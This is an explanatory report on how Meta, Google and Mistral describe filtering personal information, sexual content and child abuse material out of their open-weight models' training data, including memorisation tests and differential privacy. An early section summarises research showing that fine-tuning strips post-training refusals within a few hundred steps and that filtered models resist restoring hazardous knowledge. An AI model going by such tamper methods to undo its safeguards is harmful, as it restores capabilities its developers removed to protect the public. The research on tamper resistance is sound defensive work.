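# What Meta, Google and Mistral disclose about filtering harmful content from the training data of open-weight models

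## How training text is filtered and where developers report it

Large language models learn from text, most of it copied from the public web. That text includes home addresses, pornography, threats and instructions for making weapons, and many developers say they remove some of this material before training. This is usually called pretraining filtering. It matters most for open-weight models, whose weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, Google and the French company Mistral publish such models but not the text used to train them, so outsiders depend largely on what the companies write about their filters.

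Training has two main stages, which Meta describes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of documents, and it acquires most of its knowledge of the world. Meta pretrained the largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions and behave like an assistant, and usually to refuse harmful requests. An attacker who removes the refusals still has the knowledge the model acquired in pretraining.

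### Why filtering matters more when weights are public

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can screen every prompt and answer, and can switch the model off. It gives up both powers when it publishes the weights. In *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model card for its small open model Muse Glimmer, Meta recommends that deployers add their own guardrails. This is sensible advice, but a malicious user will ignore it. Developers also cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Farabet and Lacombe (2026) report more than one billion downloads of Google's Gemma models in *Inside the Gemmaverse*.

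Users can also remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of chosen examples. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier attempts to make post-training safeguards resist tampering and found that attackers could consistently undo them within several hundred fine-tuning steps, where a step is one update of the weights.

Filtering is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge. Removing the model's refusals then doesn't help an attacker much, because the attacker also has to supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested how hard it is to do that. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. As a proxy for dangerous knowledge, they used harmless questions on related topics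 from a multiple-choice test called WMDP. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology literature. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, more than ten times as many as models with the best post-training safeguards, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when the researchers put one in the prompt. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, prevented this, but no defense the team tried withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. The researchers also point out that someone who can find the passage could read it themselves. The models were small by current standards and were trained on 550 billion tokens, compared with 15.6 trillion for Llama 3. The result supports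 the claim that this kind of knowledge is hard to restore at this scale, but not that restoring it is impossible.

Developers still respond to the risk partly through post-training. When Meta released the weights of a much larger model in October 2026, it wrote in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model had extra safety post-training because its weights were open. The announcement does not mention pretraining filtering, so it is unclear whether Meta did any.

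### The steps of a filtering pipeline

A typical pipeline starts with cheap, crude checks and moves on to more expensive ones, so that the expensive ones have less to process.

Filtering begins with the choice of sources. The developer reviews the available sources, such as web archives, code repositories, books, scientific papers and perhaps its own users' posts, and excludes some of them entirely. This is the coarsest decision in the process, and it misses objectionable material inside a source that looks fine as a whole. An archive of biology papers, for example, holds thousands of routine studies and perhaps a handful that a cautious developer would rather leave out.

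The next filter is the domain blocklist, a list of websites from which the developer takes nothing. It takes very little computation because it checks only each page's address, not its text. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), which covers a Chinese open-weight model, reports a blocklist of about 13 million domains. A blocklist misses sites that nobody has listed yet, and objectionable posts on large general forums that developers would want to keep. It also discards every harmless page on a listed site.

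Word-count rules remove any remaining page that contains too many words from a list drawn up by the developer. Meta used such a count to find adult websites that its blocklists had missed. These rules miss euphemisms, misspellings, languages that the list doesn't cover, and technical writing that doesn't use the listed terms. They also remove a good deal of sex education, medicine and news. The InternLM2 developers kept their list of 36,289 words deliberately cautious because blocking by word can remove a large amount of usable text.

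Images need a different tool, called hash matching. Software reduces each file to a short digital fingerprint and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known illegal images, which child-protection organisations maintain. Files that match are removed. The simplest kind of fingerprint no longer matches if a single pixel changes, while more tolerant kinds still match after an image is resized or compressed. Neither kind can detect images that nobody has reported before or written descriptions.

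The filtering step that makes the finest distinctions is usually a classifier, a model that scores each document for some property such as toxicity. The developer sets a threshold and removes the documents on the wrong side of it. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on 198,184 documents, including biology papers that experts had labelled as hazardous or ordinary. In their two-stage version, the classifier scored only documents containing two or more terms from a word list, such as "pathogen". The other 91.58% of the pretraining documents would pass without further review. This kept the computation for filtering below 1% of that needed for training. A classifier tends to miss documents unlike its training examples, such as those in another language or long, otherwise harmless texts with one hazardous paragraph.

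Deduplication, the removal of surplus copies, can come at almost any point, and in InternLM2's pipeline it came before the safety filters. Meta deduplicated Llama 3's training data at three levels: it kept only the latest version of the page at each web address, removed near-identical documents, and deleted any line that appeared more than six times within a batch of 30 million documents. Rewordings and translations get through. One copy of an objectionable document normally stays in, so deduplication isn't a safety filter. However, *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) links repeated personal information in training data to models' vulnerability to privacy attacks, so removing the repeats lowers that risk to some extent.

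### Recall and false positives: a worked example

Two numbers describe how well a filter works: recall, the share of unwanted documents it catches, and the false-positive rate, the share of acceptable documents it wrongly removes. Both are hard to interpret without knowing how rare the unwanted documents are.

Suppose a developer has 10 billion documents, of which 1 in 100,000 is hazardous. That makes 100,000 hazardous documents and 9,999,900,000 harmless ones.

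| Invented filter | Hazardous documents removed | Hazardous documents that survive | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% recall, 1% false-positive rate | 95,000 | 5,000 | about 100 million |
| 99% recall, 1% false-positive rate | 99,000 | 1,000 | about 100 million |

Even with the better filter, fewer than one in a thousand removed documents is hazardous. The table also makes this filter look better than it would in practice, because raising a given classifier's recall means moving its threshold, which normally raises the false-positive rate too.

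Running a word list before the classifier reduces the number of harmless documents lost. If the list flags 8.42% of documents, as O'Brien and colleagues' did, and the classifier wrongly removes 1% of the harmless ones among them, the loss falls from 100 million harmless documents to about 8.4 million. But the filter also misses more hazardous documents, because those without the listed words never reach the classifier. If each stage catches 95% of the hazardous documents that reach it, the two together catch 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and 9,750 hazardous documents remain in the data. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to err on the side of removing too much, so their strongest filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list flagged.

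A developer could truthfully write "we filtered our data for hazardous content" whether its filter caught 50% of that content or 99%. The claim is informative only with figures, which developers rarely publish. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what several large developers had published by mid-2025 about filtering harmful content. They found no precise account of what the developers had filtered, how they had done it, how much they had removed, or how they had judged the result.

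### Where developers describe their filters

Most of what the public knows about filtering comes from four kinds of document. The most detailed is the technical report, which the team that built the model writes mainly for other researchers and publishes voluntarily. The level of detail varies a lot, even within one company. Meta's Llama 3 paper describes the data pipeline step by step, but Meta disclosed much less about Llama 2. *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an openly published training corpus, summarises Meta's disclosures and lists the origin of Llama 2's data as "N/A", apart from a note that Meta avoided its own users' data.

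A model card is shorter and more practical. The developer publishes it with the weights, also voluntarily, for people deciding whether and how to use the model. Google's *Gemma* (2024), the card for Gemma 2, is a representative example. It covers the model's inputs and outputs, training data, hardware, test scores, intended uses and risks, and describes data filtering in three bullet points. Muse Glimmer's card describes the training data in one row of a table.

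Safety or preparedness reports cover severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A company's own safety staff write them for outside experts, policymakers and large customers, and the company largely decides what goes in. Meta assesses these risks under a framework it wrote. It judged Muse Glimmer too weak to count as "Frontier AI" under that framework but assessed it anyway as a precaution. The results are in the model card, which refers readers to the longer *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* for the methods. A smaller open-weight model may therefore have no separate report.

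Of these documents, only the public summary of training content has a form fixed by EU law. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must fill in a European Commission template and publish it on its own website and wherever it distributes the model. The summary is meant for people with legal interests in the data, especially copyright holders. Free and open-source models are not exempt. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before August 2025. This later deadline covers Llama models up to Llama 4 and Gemma models up to Gemma 3, if they were on that market in time. It does not cover Mistral Large 3, which Mistral released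 in December 2025 and classes as a general-purpose AI model.

### The models and their release dates

The table lists the main open-weight releases from the three companies up to early December 2026. It leaves out many smaller and specialised models, especially from Mistral, whose *Models Overview* lists many of them.

| Year | Meta | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Llama 1 (February), Llama 2 (July) | | Mistral 7B (September), Mixtral 8x7B (December) |
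| 2024 | Llama 3 (April), Llama 3.1 (July) | Gemma 1 (February), Gemma 2 (June) | Mixtral 8x22B (April), Mistral Large 2 (July) |
| 2025 | Llama 4 (April) | Gemma 3 (March) | Mistral Small 3 (January), Mistral Large 3 and Ministral 3 (December) |
| 2026 | Muse Glimmer (August), Muse Spark Open (October) | Gemma 4 (12B version in June) | Mistral Small 4 (March), Mistral Medium 3.5 (April), Mistral Large 4 (October) |

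Meta at first gave Llama 1's weights only to researchers who applied for them. After Llama 4, it published no open weights for 16 months, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026), and then released open weights again under a new name. Google has kept to one family, Gemma. Gemma 4 is still the newest version on its documentation site, Google DeepMind's *Google Gemma Open Models*, and *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) announced a laptop-sized version in June.

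The two newest entries are also very large. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and is the open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta had previously kept closed. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters. Mistral opened a public preview on 6 October, and *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 29 October as the date it released the weights.

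Meta made Muse Glimmer by distillation, which means training it to imitate the outputs of another model, the larger Muse Spark. Some of what Muse Glimmer learned may therefore come from documents used only to train Muse Spark, and a filter on Muse Glimmer's own training text would not have covered those documents.

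## Personal information

Meta, Google and Mistral all say that they filter out some personal information, meaning information that identifies a particular person, such as a name, home address or phone number. Model reports often call it PII, short for personally identifiable information. None of the three companies promises to remove all of it, and few users would want that, because a model that had never seen a name could not answer a question about Marie Curie. The important details are therefore which personal information a developer removes and how.

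### Removing a site, a page or a phone number

Suppose a village football club's website has 400 pages of match reports and one page with the youth coach's name and mobile number.

A developer could put the whole site on a domain blocklist. This takes little effort, but it also removes 400 harmless pages. It makes more sense for sites that consist mostly of personal details, such as directories of people's addresses. The football club would not be on anyone's blocklist, so the coach's number would stay in the training data.

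Removing only the page with the personal information would keep the match reports in the training data. Software would then have to check every web page, and the developer would have to decide how much personal information a page can contain before it is removed. If the limit were five phone numbers, a page with one would stay in the data.

Masking is the most fine-grained method. Software replaces a personal detail, such as a phone number, with a placeholder, and the model still learns from the rest of the sentence. Software can find phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers fairly easily because they follow patterns. Names are harder, since many are also ordinary words and the software has to distinguish private people from public figures. Masking also leaves the context in place, so "the youth coach" of a named village club still identifies her to anyone in the village, even if her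 name is masked.

*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), a study of stereotypes in language models, notes that the developers of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, masked personal information in its training data. They also published that data, so anyone can check what they masked. Meta describes dropping whole sites. Google and Mistral don't say which method they use.

### Meta's site filters and its users' posts

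*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) says that Meta "made an effort to remove data from certain sites" that it knew to hold a high volume of personal information about private individuals. This claim covers only sites Meta already knew about, and only an effort to remove their data. *Dolma* points out that Meta did not name the sites. Meta also did not say how much text it had removed. It did state firmly that the training data included nothing from its own products or services.

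The wording for Llama 3 is a little stronger. In its announcement of the first Llama 3 models, Meta (2024) wrote that it had "excluded or removed" data from certain sources of this kind and had followed its standard privacy reviews. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, published three months later, described filters for websites "likely to contain" unsafe content or high volumes of PII. The word "likely" suggests that Meta estimated how much personal information a site held and did not rely only on a list of known sites, but the company did not explain how it made the estimate. For languages other than English, Meta mentioned websites likely to contain PII and left out "high volumes". Read literally, this filter would exclude most of the web, so the difference is probably just looser wording.

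All of these statements concern whole sites. They don't cover the personal information scattered across ordinary sites, in club pages, obituaries and local court reports. Meta's deduplication may have removed some of it by accident. It would probably have removed a contact line repeated at the bottom of every page of a site, but it would leave in a coach's phone number that appears only once.

Meta changed its training data sources with Llama 4. The model card lists public posts on Instagram and Facebook, and people's interactions with Meta AI, among the training data. Meta gives the same sources on its transparency page about training data, which covers its AI models in general, including the openly available ones. Meta also acknowledges there that the data may include names and other details that people share publicly.

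Filtering out whole sites can't protect personal information in the Facebook posts Meta wants to train on, so any protection has to be applied within the posts. Meta writes that it applies "extensive cleaning, processing and modification" to its datasets, and that these efforts "may include" de-identifying certain data, which means removing or replacing the details that link a text to a person. This wording doesn't commit Meta to de-identifying data for any particular model. Meta also doesn't list the details it removes, so a reader can't tell whether it would remove a name in a post or only the account name attached to it.

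Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta under EU privacy law, published a somewhat firmer statement on 21 May 2025, after reviewing Meta's plan to train on public posts by adults in the EU. It listed measures that Meta had adopted after the review, including de-identification, filtering of the training datasets and filters on the models' outputs, but didn't describe them or give figures. The regulator also required Meta to report on how well the safeguards worked, and expected that report in October 2025. The measures are weak evidence about Llama 4, which Meta had released in April, before it began training on these EU posts.

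### Google's "certain personal information"

In the Gemma 1 report, Google wrote that it filters the pretraining data to remove "certain personal information or other sensitive data", and it has used nearly the same sentence since. Google also wrote that it used heuristics (simple hand-written rules) and classifiers to remove "harmful or low-quality content", but it is unclear whether it also used these tools to find personal information. Elsewhere in the report, Google mentions only "automated techniques".

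*Gemma 2* (2024) states that the Gemma Team at Google DeepMind used the same filtering techniques as for Gemma 1. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) again says that the team removes "certain personal information and other sensitive data", but no longer says that the techniques are the same. Google could have tightened or loosened the filter between the two versions without changing this description.

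In all three reports, Google also promises to "reduce the risk of recitation by minimizing the proliferation of sensitive outputs". Recitation here means repeating training text. The rest of the phrase could mean that Google removes extra copies of sensitive passages, but the company doesn't explain it.

Google's claim to filter "certain" personal information is accurate, since no filter catches everything, but it leaves most of the details open. It is unclear whether Google removes some kinds of information, such as bank details, but leaves others, such as home addresses, and whether it protects only private individuals or everyone. It is also unclear whether the filter works as well in other languages as in English. Poor performance in other languages would matter more for Gemma 3, because Google increased the share of multilingual text in its training data. Nor is it clear whether Google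 drops whole documents or masks details within them.

Google sells a scanning tool, Google Cloud Sensitive Data Protection, that looks for categories such as names, email addresses, phone numbers and account numbers and sorts its findings into three levels of severity. Google used this tool to check the Gemma models' output, but it doesn't say whether it also used it on the training data. If it did, it could be far more specific than "certain" by adding one sentence that lists the categories and severity levels it removed.

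Descriptions of the filtering also tend to omit the qualifier "certain". The data section of the Gemma 2 model card, Google's *Model Page* (2024), refers to "certain personal information", but in the risks section Google writes that it trained the models on data "filtered for removal of PII". *Reading Between the Prompts* likewise describes Gemma 2's training data as filtered to remove personal information. A developer who saw only the shorter version might conclude that the model learned no one's address, a claim Google has not made.

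### Mistral's privacy policy

Mistral disclosed little about training data in its early papers, and its clearest statement on personal information is in a legal document. Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), in the version effective from 28 November 2025, states that its models learn from public internet data, some of which may still be personal despite the company's "good practices" for filtering it out. The policy covers the whole company and doesn't describe these practices or name any model. It therefore doesn't show whether Mistral filtered the data for Mistral 7B in 2023 in the same way as the data for Mistral Large 3, which came out a few days after this version took effect.

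Under the same policy, Mistral AI may also train on users' prompts and the models' answers unless the user opts out. It exempted its Team and Enterprise plans and the paid version of its API. Its statement about filtering covers the public web data but not these chats.

EU law gives people the right to ask a company to delete their personal data. Mistral warns that "your rights have technical limitations" when a request concerns model training, and that meeting such a request may be complex. Removing one person's details from a trained model is difficult, which is another reason to filter personal data before training.

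Mistral has since changed the policy. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes an April 2026 version on its page *Third-Party Training Dataset Disclosure*. In that version, Mistral adds that it sometimes trains on third-party datasets, which may also contain personal data even if both the suppliers and Mistral use "good practices" to filter it. ConductAtlas also reports that in July 2026 Mistral deleted its commitment not to train on data from Enterprise and paid interface customers, but did not state that it now trains on that data.

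### What the developers' memorisation tests found

Much of the worry about personal information is that a model will repeat it. Meta and Google have both tested for this. The basic test is to give the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and see whether it continues word for word. This test requires access to the training data, so outsiders need other methods to extract such text from these models.

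Meta sampled passages that occurred with different frequencies in the Llama 3 training data, and varied their length, language and subject. It counted a passage as memorised if the model's output contained the exact continuation, then weighted the results by how common each kind of passage was. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives these rates, with Llama 2 as a baseline in one of the three scenarios:

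| Model | English, 50 tokens | All languages, 50 tokens | All languages, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.20% | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.26% | 0.24% | 1.11% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.47% | – | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.60% | 0.55% | 3.56% |
| Llama 3 405B | 1.13% | 1.03% | 3.91% |

These rates are almost 30% higher than those for Llama 2 models of similar size, though Meta calls them low and "roughly on par" with Llama 2. The comparison is rough because Meta tested each generation on its own training data. The largest model memorised more than four times as often as the smallest. Meta acknowledges that exact matching misses near-copies and that other prompts might extract more memorised text. More importantly for this section, Meta gives no separate figure for personal information, so the memorised passages could be software licences and Bible verses or people's contact details.

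Google tested whether Gemma 1 had memorised training data, including personal information. It took 10,000 documents from each of its data sources, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and checked whether the model's next 50 tokens matched the document's. Including near-copies, in which up to 10% of the text differed, raised the total by about half. Google then ran its scanning tool on the memorised outputs. The tool found nothing at the highest severity level but found some possible personal information at the lower levels. Google notes that the tool matches patterns without regard to context and raises many false alarms, so the true amount is probably smaller.

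The results improved with each version. Gemma 2 memorised fewer than 0.1% of the passages exactly, and the scan again found nothing at the highest severity level. *Gemma 2* reports that lower-severity personal information made up 0.00026% of memorised data, or about one part in 385,000, but it is unclear what Google counted. If it counted outputs, it would have needed at least 385,000 memorised ones to find a single case. That would have taken more than 385 million test prompts, because fewer than one in a thousand prompts produced a memorised output. Google doesn't state how many prompts it used, but it used about a million in a later test of the same kind. The figure may be a share of all the text tested, or Google may have counted tokens. The amount is very small under any of these readings.

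The scan found no personal information at any level in the memorised outputs of any Gemma 3 model. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* also states that approximate memorisation was roughly 24 times as common as exact memorisation, so checking only for exact matches can miss much of what a model has memorised.

These are good results, and Google's design suits the question better than Meta's. But the tests can't rule out that a model has memorised personal details. A phone number is perhaps ten tokens long. If a model could output the football coach's number on request but couldn't reproduce the 50 tokens around it, the test would record no memorisation.

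The tests also don't show how well the filters work. Google drew its samples from the training data, so the tests measure how much of the text that passed the filters the models repeat. If the scanner finds no personal information in a model's output, that could mean that little was left in the data, or that the model memorised little text of any kind. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* supports the second explanation at least in part, since Gemma 3 memorised much less text of all kinds than earlier models. To distinguish between the two explanations, Google would have to run its scanner on the training data and publish the result.

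### VaultGemma and differential privacy

Google has also tried an approach that doesn't depend on recognising personal information. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter open-weight model trained from the start with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single piece of training data can affect the model. Google used the same data and filters as for the largest Gemma 2 model.

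In ordinary training, a model's weights change slightly after each batch of text, and one unusual passage can change them noticeably. Sinha and colleagues split their text into sequences of 1,024 tokens and limited how much each sequence could change the weights. They then added random noise to the combined change from each batch of about 518,000 sequences. The noise is large enough to hide whether any one sequence was present, but the model can still learn patterns common to many sequences.

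The guarantee compares the actual training data, D, with a version D′ in which one sequence is blank. Training involves chance, so each dataset could produce many different models. For any set S of possible models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. Sinha and colleagues guarantee an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since e² is about 7.4, the presence of one sequence can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely.

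Suppose the coach's number appears in one sequence, and a model trained without it would produce it by chance once in a billion tries. VaultGemma would produce it at most about 7.5 times in a billion, so an attacker would learn essentially nothing.

The guarantee covers each sequence separately, even when two are identical, so it weakens quickly when the number appears in more than one. For two sequences the factor is e⁴, or about 55. For seven it is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which guarantees almost nothing. Even a number on only one web page can appear in several sequences, because Sinha and colleagues sampled some documents up to seven times, though they sampled documents from most sources fewer than three times. These factors are upper limits, and the real leakage may be far lower.

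A filter can remove a phone number whether it appears on one page or a thousand, but it can't protect anything it fails to recognise, such as an unusual medical history told without a name. Differential privacy can protect that history without identifying it as personal, as long as it appears in only one or a few sequences. It therefore makes sense to use both.

Sinha and colleagues ran the 50-token test on about a million training samples and detected no exact or approximate memorisation. They found some memorisation in every earlier Gemma model they compared, including Gemma 2, which had the same filters. Filtering evidently did not stop Gemma 2 from memorising text, although it may have made that text less sensitive.

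The protection lowers the model's accuracy. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2, against 39.8 for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. On an easy set of school science questions, it scored 51.8 against 71.3. Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so privacy doesn't account for the whole difference, but the researchers rate VaultGemma as roughly equal to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Some of the loss is probably inherent in the method, because the noise that hides private details also hides facts that appear on only a handful of pages.

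## Sexual content and child sexual abuse material

Developers remove adult content and child sexual abuse material (CSAM) for different reasons, though model reports often mention them close together. Adult pornography is legal in most countries, so a developer can weigh the benefit of removing it against the loss of harmless text. CSAM is illegal to possess almost everywhere, so a developer has to look for it and remove it whatever the effect on the model. CSAM is also far rarer, so a filter may have to find a few thousand images among billions.

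Removing adult pornography from the training data of image-generating models also helps prevent them from producing child sexual abuse material. These models can combine things they learned separately, so a model trained on adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children may be able to produce abuse images even if its training data contained none.

### Adult websites and adult images

Meta explains its filtering of sexual content more clearly than Google or Mistral. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta removed domains known to contain adult content and domains it had ranked as harmful under its safety standards. Removing whole domains works fairly well for pornography because the big commercial sites publish little else.

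Meta counted "dirty words" to catch adult websites missing from its lists of blocked domains. For example, a new pornographic site would pass the domain check, but the count would flag a 300-word page if 25 of the words were on the word list. A clinic's page about contraception might contain five of the same words, and whether the filter removes it depends on the limit. Meta cites a 2020 paper by Raffel and colleagues for the method, but doesn't publish its word list, its limit, the number of domains it blocked or the amount of text it removed.

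Meta said it aimed to filter out adult websites, a narrower target than sexual writing in general. An erotic story on a general fiction site would pass the domain check, and it would also pass the count of explicit words if it used euphemisms. Meta describes that count alongside rules for removing error messages and other low-quality text, so it may have seen pornography partly as a quality problem.

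For its image recognition experiments, Meta also removed image-caption pairs it considered NSFW ("not safe for work"), a label it applied to both violent and sexual content. Meta wrote that it believed this made the model safer without making it less helpful, but it reported no experiment testing this.

Google doesn't mention adult content in the data section of the Gemma 2 model card. It mentions only filtering for "content quality and safety in line with our policies", which could well cover pornography. Mistral has described removing nudity from image data, though not in a model card.

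Some developers of open image datasets publish much more. *MONET* (2026), a paper on a dataset for training image generators, describes using three NSFW classifiers, two of them public, and removing every image that at least one of them flagged. This rule catches more unwanted images than any single classifier would, but it also removes more acceptable images by mistake. It removed 1.19 million images in total. Another 1.29 million were removed because they were missing from a vetted version of the source dataset, leaving 118.6 million.

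*mOSCAR* (2024), which describes a multilingual dataset of web pages, reports a manual check of the dataset's NSFW image filter. Of 1,000 images the filter had removed, 63.4% were NSFW, so more than a third of those removals were mistakes. A check of 1,000 images it had kept found nothing objectionable. However, even if 0.3% of the kept images were NSFW, a sample of that size would have about a 5% chance of containing none of them. In a dataset of 100 million images, 0.3% would be 300,000. None of the three companies has published a check of this kind for adult content.

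### The abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory showed that some image generators had trained on real images of child sexual abuse. Researchers had generally thought that the models could produce abuse imagery only by combining adult pornography with harmless photographs of children, Fortune (2023) reported. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) examined LAION-5B, a public index of more than five billion web images and their captions that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators.

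Thiel started with images that LAION's classifier had marked as unsafe, and sent their web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool for hash matching. According to the AI Incident Database, he also searched for images similar to the matches. He found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and 404 Media reported that outside organisations had validated 1,008 of them. The suspected instances make up less than one image in a million, but the true number was probably higher, because hash matching finds only images that someone has already reported.

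LAION withdrew the dataset, then published a cleaned version in August 2024. It had removed 2,236 links after comparing the dataset with lists from child-protection organisations (LAION, 2024). The removed links included the 1,008 that Thiel's partners had validated.

Meta cites Thiel's study in the Llama 3 paper to explain its precautions. It says it scanned all its training images for CSAM using perceptual hashing methods such as PhotoDNA, which can recognise an image even after it has been altered. It also used its own classifiers, which can in principle find images that nobody has reported before. This is the most specific statement about CSAM that any of the three companies has made about a named model family, but it covers only the image data. Meta's description of Llama 3's text data doesn't mention CSAM.

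### "CSAM filtering" for a text-only model

Google's statement about Gemma is harder to interpret. In the Gemma 2 model card, Google writes that it applied "rigorous" CSAM filtering "at multiple stages in the data preparation process". It doesn't mention hash matching, classifiers or any other method, and gives no figures. Gemma 2 is also a text-only model, and Google describes its training data as text, so there should have been no images in it to remove.

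CSAM is usually defined as covering only images and video. Mistral AI's *Child abuse prevention*, a page of commitments, defines it as a "visual depiction (image/video)" of sexually explicit conduct involving a minor. The page also uses a broader term, child sexual exploitation material (CSEM), which includes things a text model can learn from, such as grooming messages, sexual extortion, advertisements for abuse images and text that promotes sexual interest in children.

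Google does not make clear how it filtered CSAM. It may have dropped web pages on which it found abuse images before extracting the text from the rest, or excluded whole sites with a history of hosting such images. It may also have used "CSAM" loosely to include written material, and run a classifier over the text itself. Of these methods, only a text classifier would catch a sexual story about a child on an ordinary fiction site, because the page has no images and the site is not on a blocklist.

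Google's *Progress update* (2025), a policy paper on child safety, gives a little more detail. It says that Google uses hash matching and child safety classifiers to remove CSAM and "other exploitative and illegal content" from its training datasets, but this describes the company's general practice. For Gemma, the paper again refers to "CSAM filtering" at "multiple stages" and links to the model card, which doesn't specify the methods Google used.

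Google also writes that many of its training datasets come from sources with existing child safety protections, such as Google Search. It removed more than 400,000 web addresses from the Search index for CSAM in the first half of 2024 and more than 880,000 in the second. Google doesn't say whether the text for Gemma came from pages in that index. If it did, these removals would have kept some harmful pages out of the training data.

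### The Safety by Design commitments

Google wrote the policy paper to report on a commitment it made in April 2024, when it joined Meta, Mistral and other companies in adopting a set of principles called Safety by Design. Two nonprofits drew up the principles: Thorn, which builds tools for detecting child sexual abuse material, and All Tech Is Human. The principles cover a model's development, release and maintenance.

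Each company promised to avoid training data sources with a known risk of containing CSAM or CSEM, to detect and remove any such material from its training data, and to report confirmed CSAM to the authorities. The companies also promised to address the risk from having both depictions of children and adult sexual content in the training data of models that generate images, video or audio. Since CSEM includes text, the promise to detect and remove it also applies to language models.

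The commitments are voluntary and leave the companies some discretion. Meta announced that it would apply the principles "as appropriate". Mistral wrote that it would "work towards implementing" them, but also listed specific measures it would take, such as putting a child safety section in its model cards.

The companies also agreed to report their progress. Thorn recommended reports every three months, but Meta, Google and Mistral chose to report annually. As a result, *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025) covers only three smaller companies. The larger companies first appear in *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), the annual report for April 2024 to April 2025. That period ended before Meta released its Muse models, Google released Gemma 4 and Mistral released Mistral Large 3.

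Thorn did not audit any of the companies' answers. It offered to compare what each company had done with what it had promised, but the report contains no such comparison on training data for Meta, Google or Mistral. Google's entry on training data closely follows the policy paper it submitted. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI also submitted documents, but the chapter on training data has no entry for them.

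### What the companies told Thorn about their training data

Meta told Thorn that its policy is to filter data sources so that they contain no images or videos of CSAM, and that it had done so for every Llama generation up to Llama 4. Because the policy covers images and videos, it has little relevance to Llama 2, a text model. Meta also said that it doesn't filter datasets that people have fully reviewed, or data from platforms that appear to screen for CSAM themselves. To assess a platform, it considers whether the terms of service prohibit CSAM and whether the platform publicly states that it monitors for CSAM and removes it with standard tools.

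The exception for platforms relies on filtering that Meta doesn't control, or at least doesn't apply at the time of training. Facebook and Instagram would presumably qualify, and Meta trained Llama 4 on public posts from both. Meta's platforms search for CSAM on a very large scale. They sent most of the more than 20 million reports that the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) received from industry in 2024, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a republished Bloomberg story. The exception may therefore be reasonable, but because of it, "all data sources" in Meta's statement doesn't mean that Meta scanned every file again before training.

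Mistral reported that it excludes domains known to be associated with illegal or "problematic" content and runs its own classifiers over the data before training. For images, the classifiers remove all nudity. Mistral told Thorn that it doesn't then examine what the removed images show, because it wants to spare its staff from seeing them. Without looking, Mistral probably can't tell how much of the removed material was CSAM, and it is hard to see how it could report confirmed CSAM to the authorities. Mistral declined to disclose how well its classifiers perform.

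Mistral was the only one of the three companies to give a figure for how much of its training data it had checked. It reported that it had "audited and updated" 100% of its datasets for CSAM and CSEM. Portnoff and Simpson explain in a footnote that the figure refers to Mistral's NSFW filtering. They add that CSAM can look different from other nudity, for example because the people who make it use poor equipment or try to hide where they are, and that exploitative images of children may contain no nudity. So the figure means that Mistral ran a nudity filter on all its datasets, but it doesn't show how much of the CSAM in them the filter caught. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a blog post published with the annual report, says more generally that developers need tools built specifically for CSAM.

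Mistral had not yet added a child safety section to its model cards. It told Thorn that it was waiting for the final details of the EU's AI Act.

The table compares the statements. "Not stated" means only that the company didn't mention the method there.

| Statement | Data covered | Hash matching | Classifiers | Amount found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3 paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Training images | Yes, such as PhotoDNA | Yes, Meta's own | Not stated |
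| Meta's answer to Portnoff and Simpson | Images and videos, Llama 1 to 4 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gemma 2 model card, Google | Text | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Child safety paper, Google | Google's training datasets in general | Yes | Yes | "A number of instances" in early 2025 |
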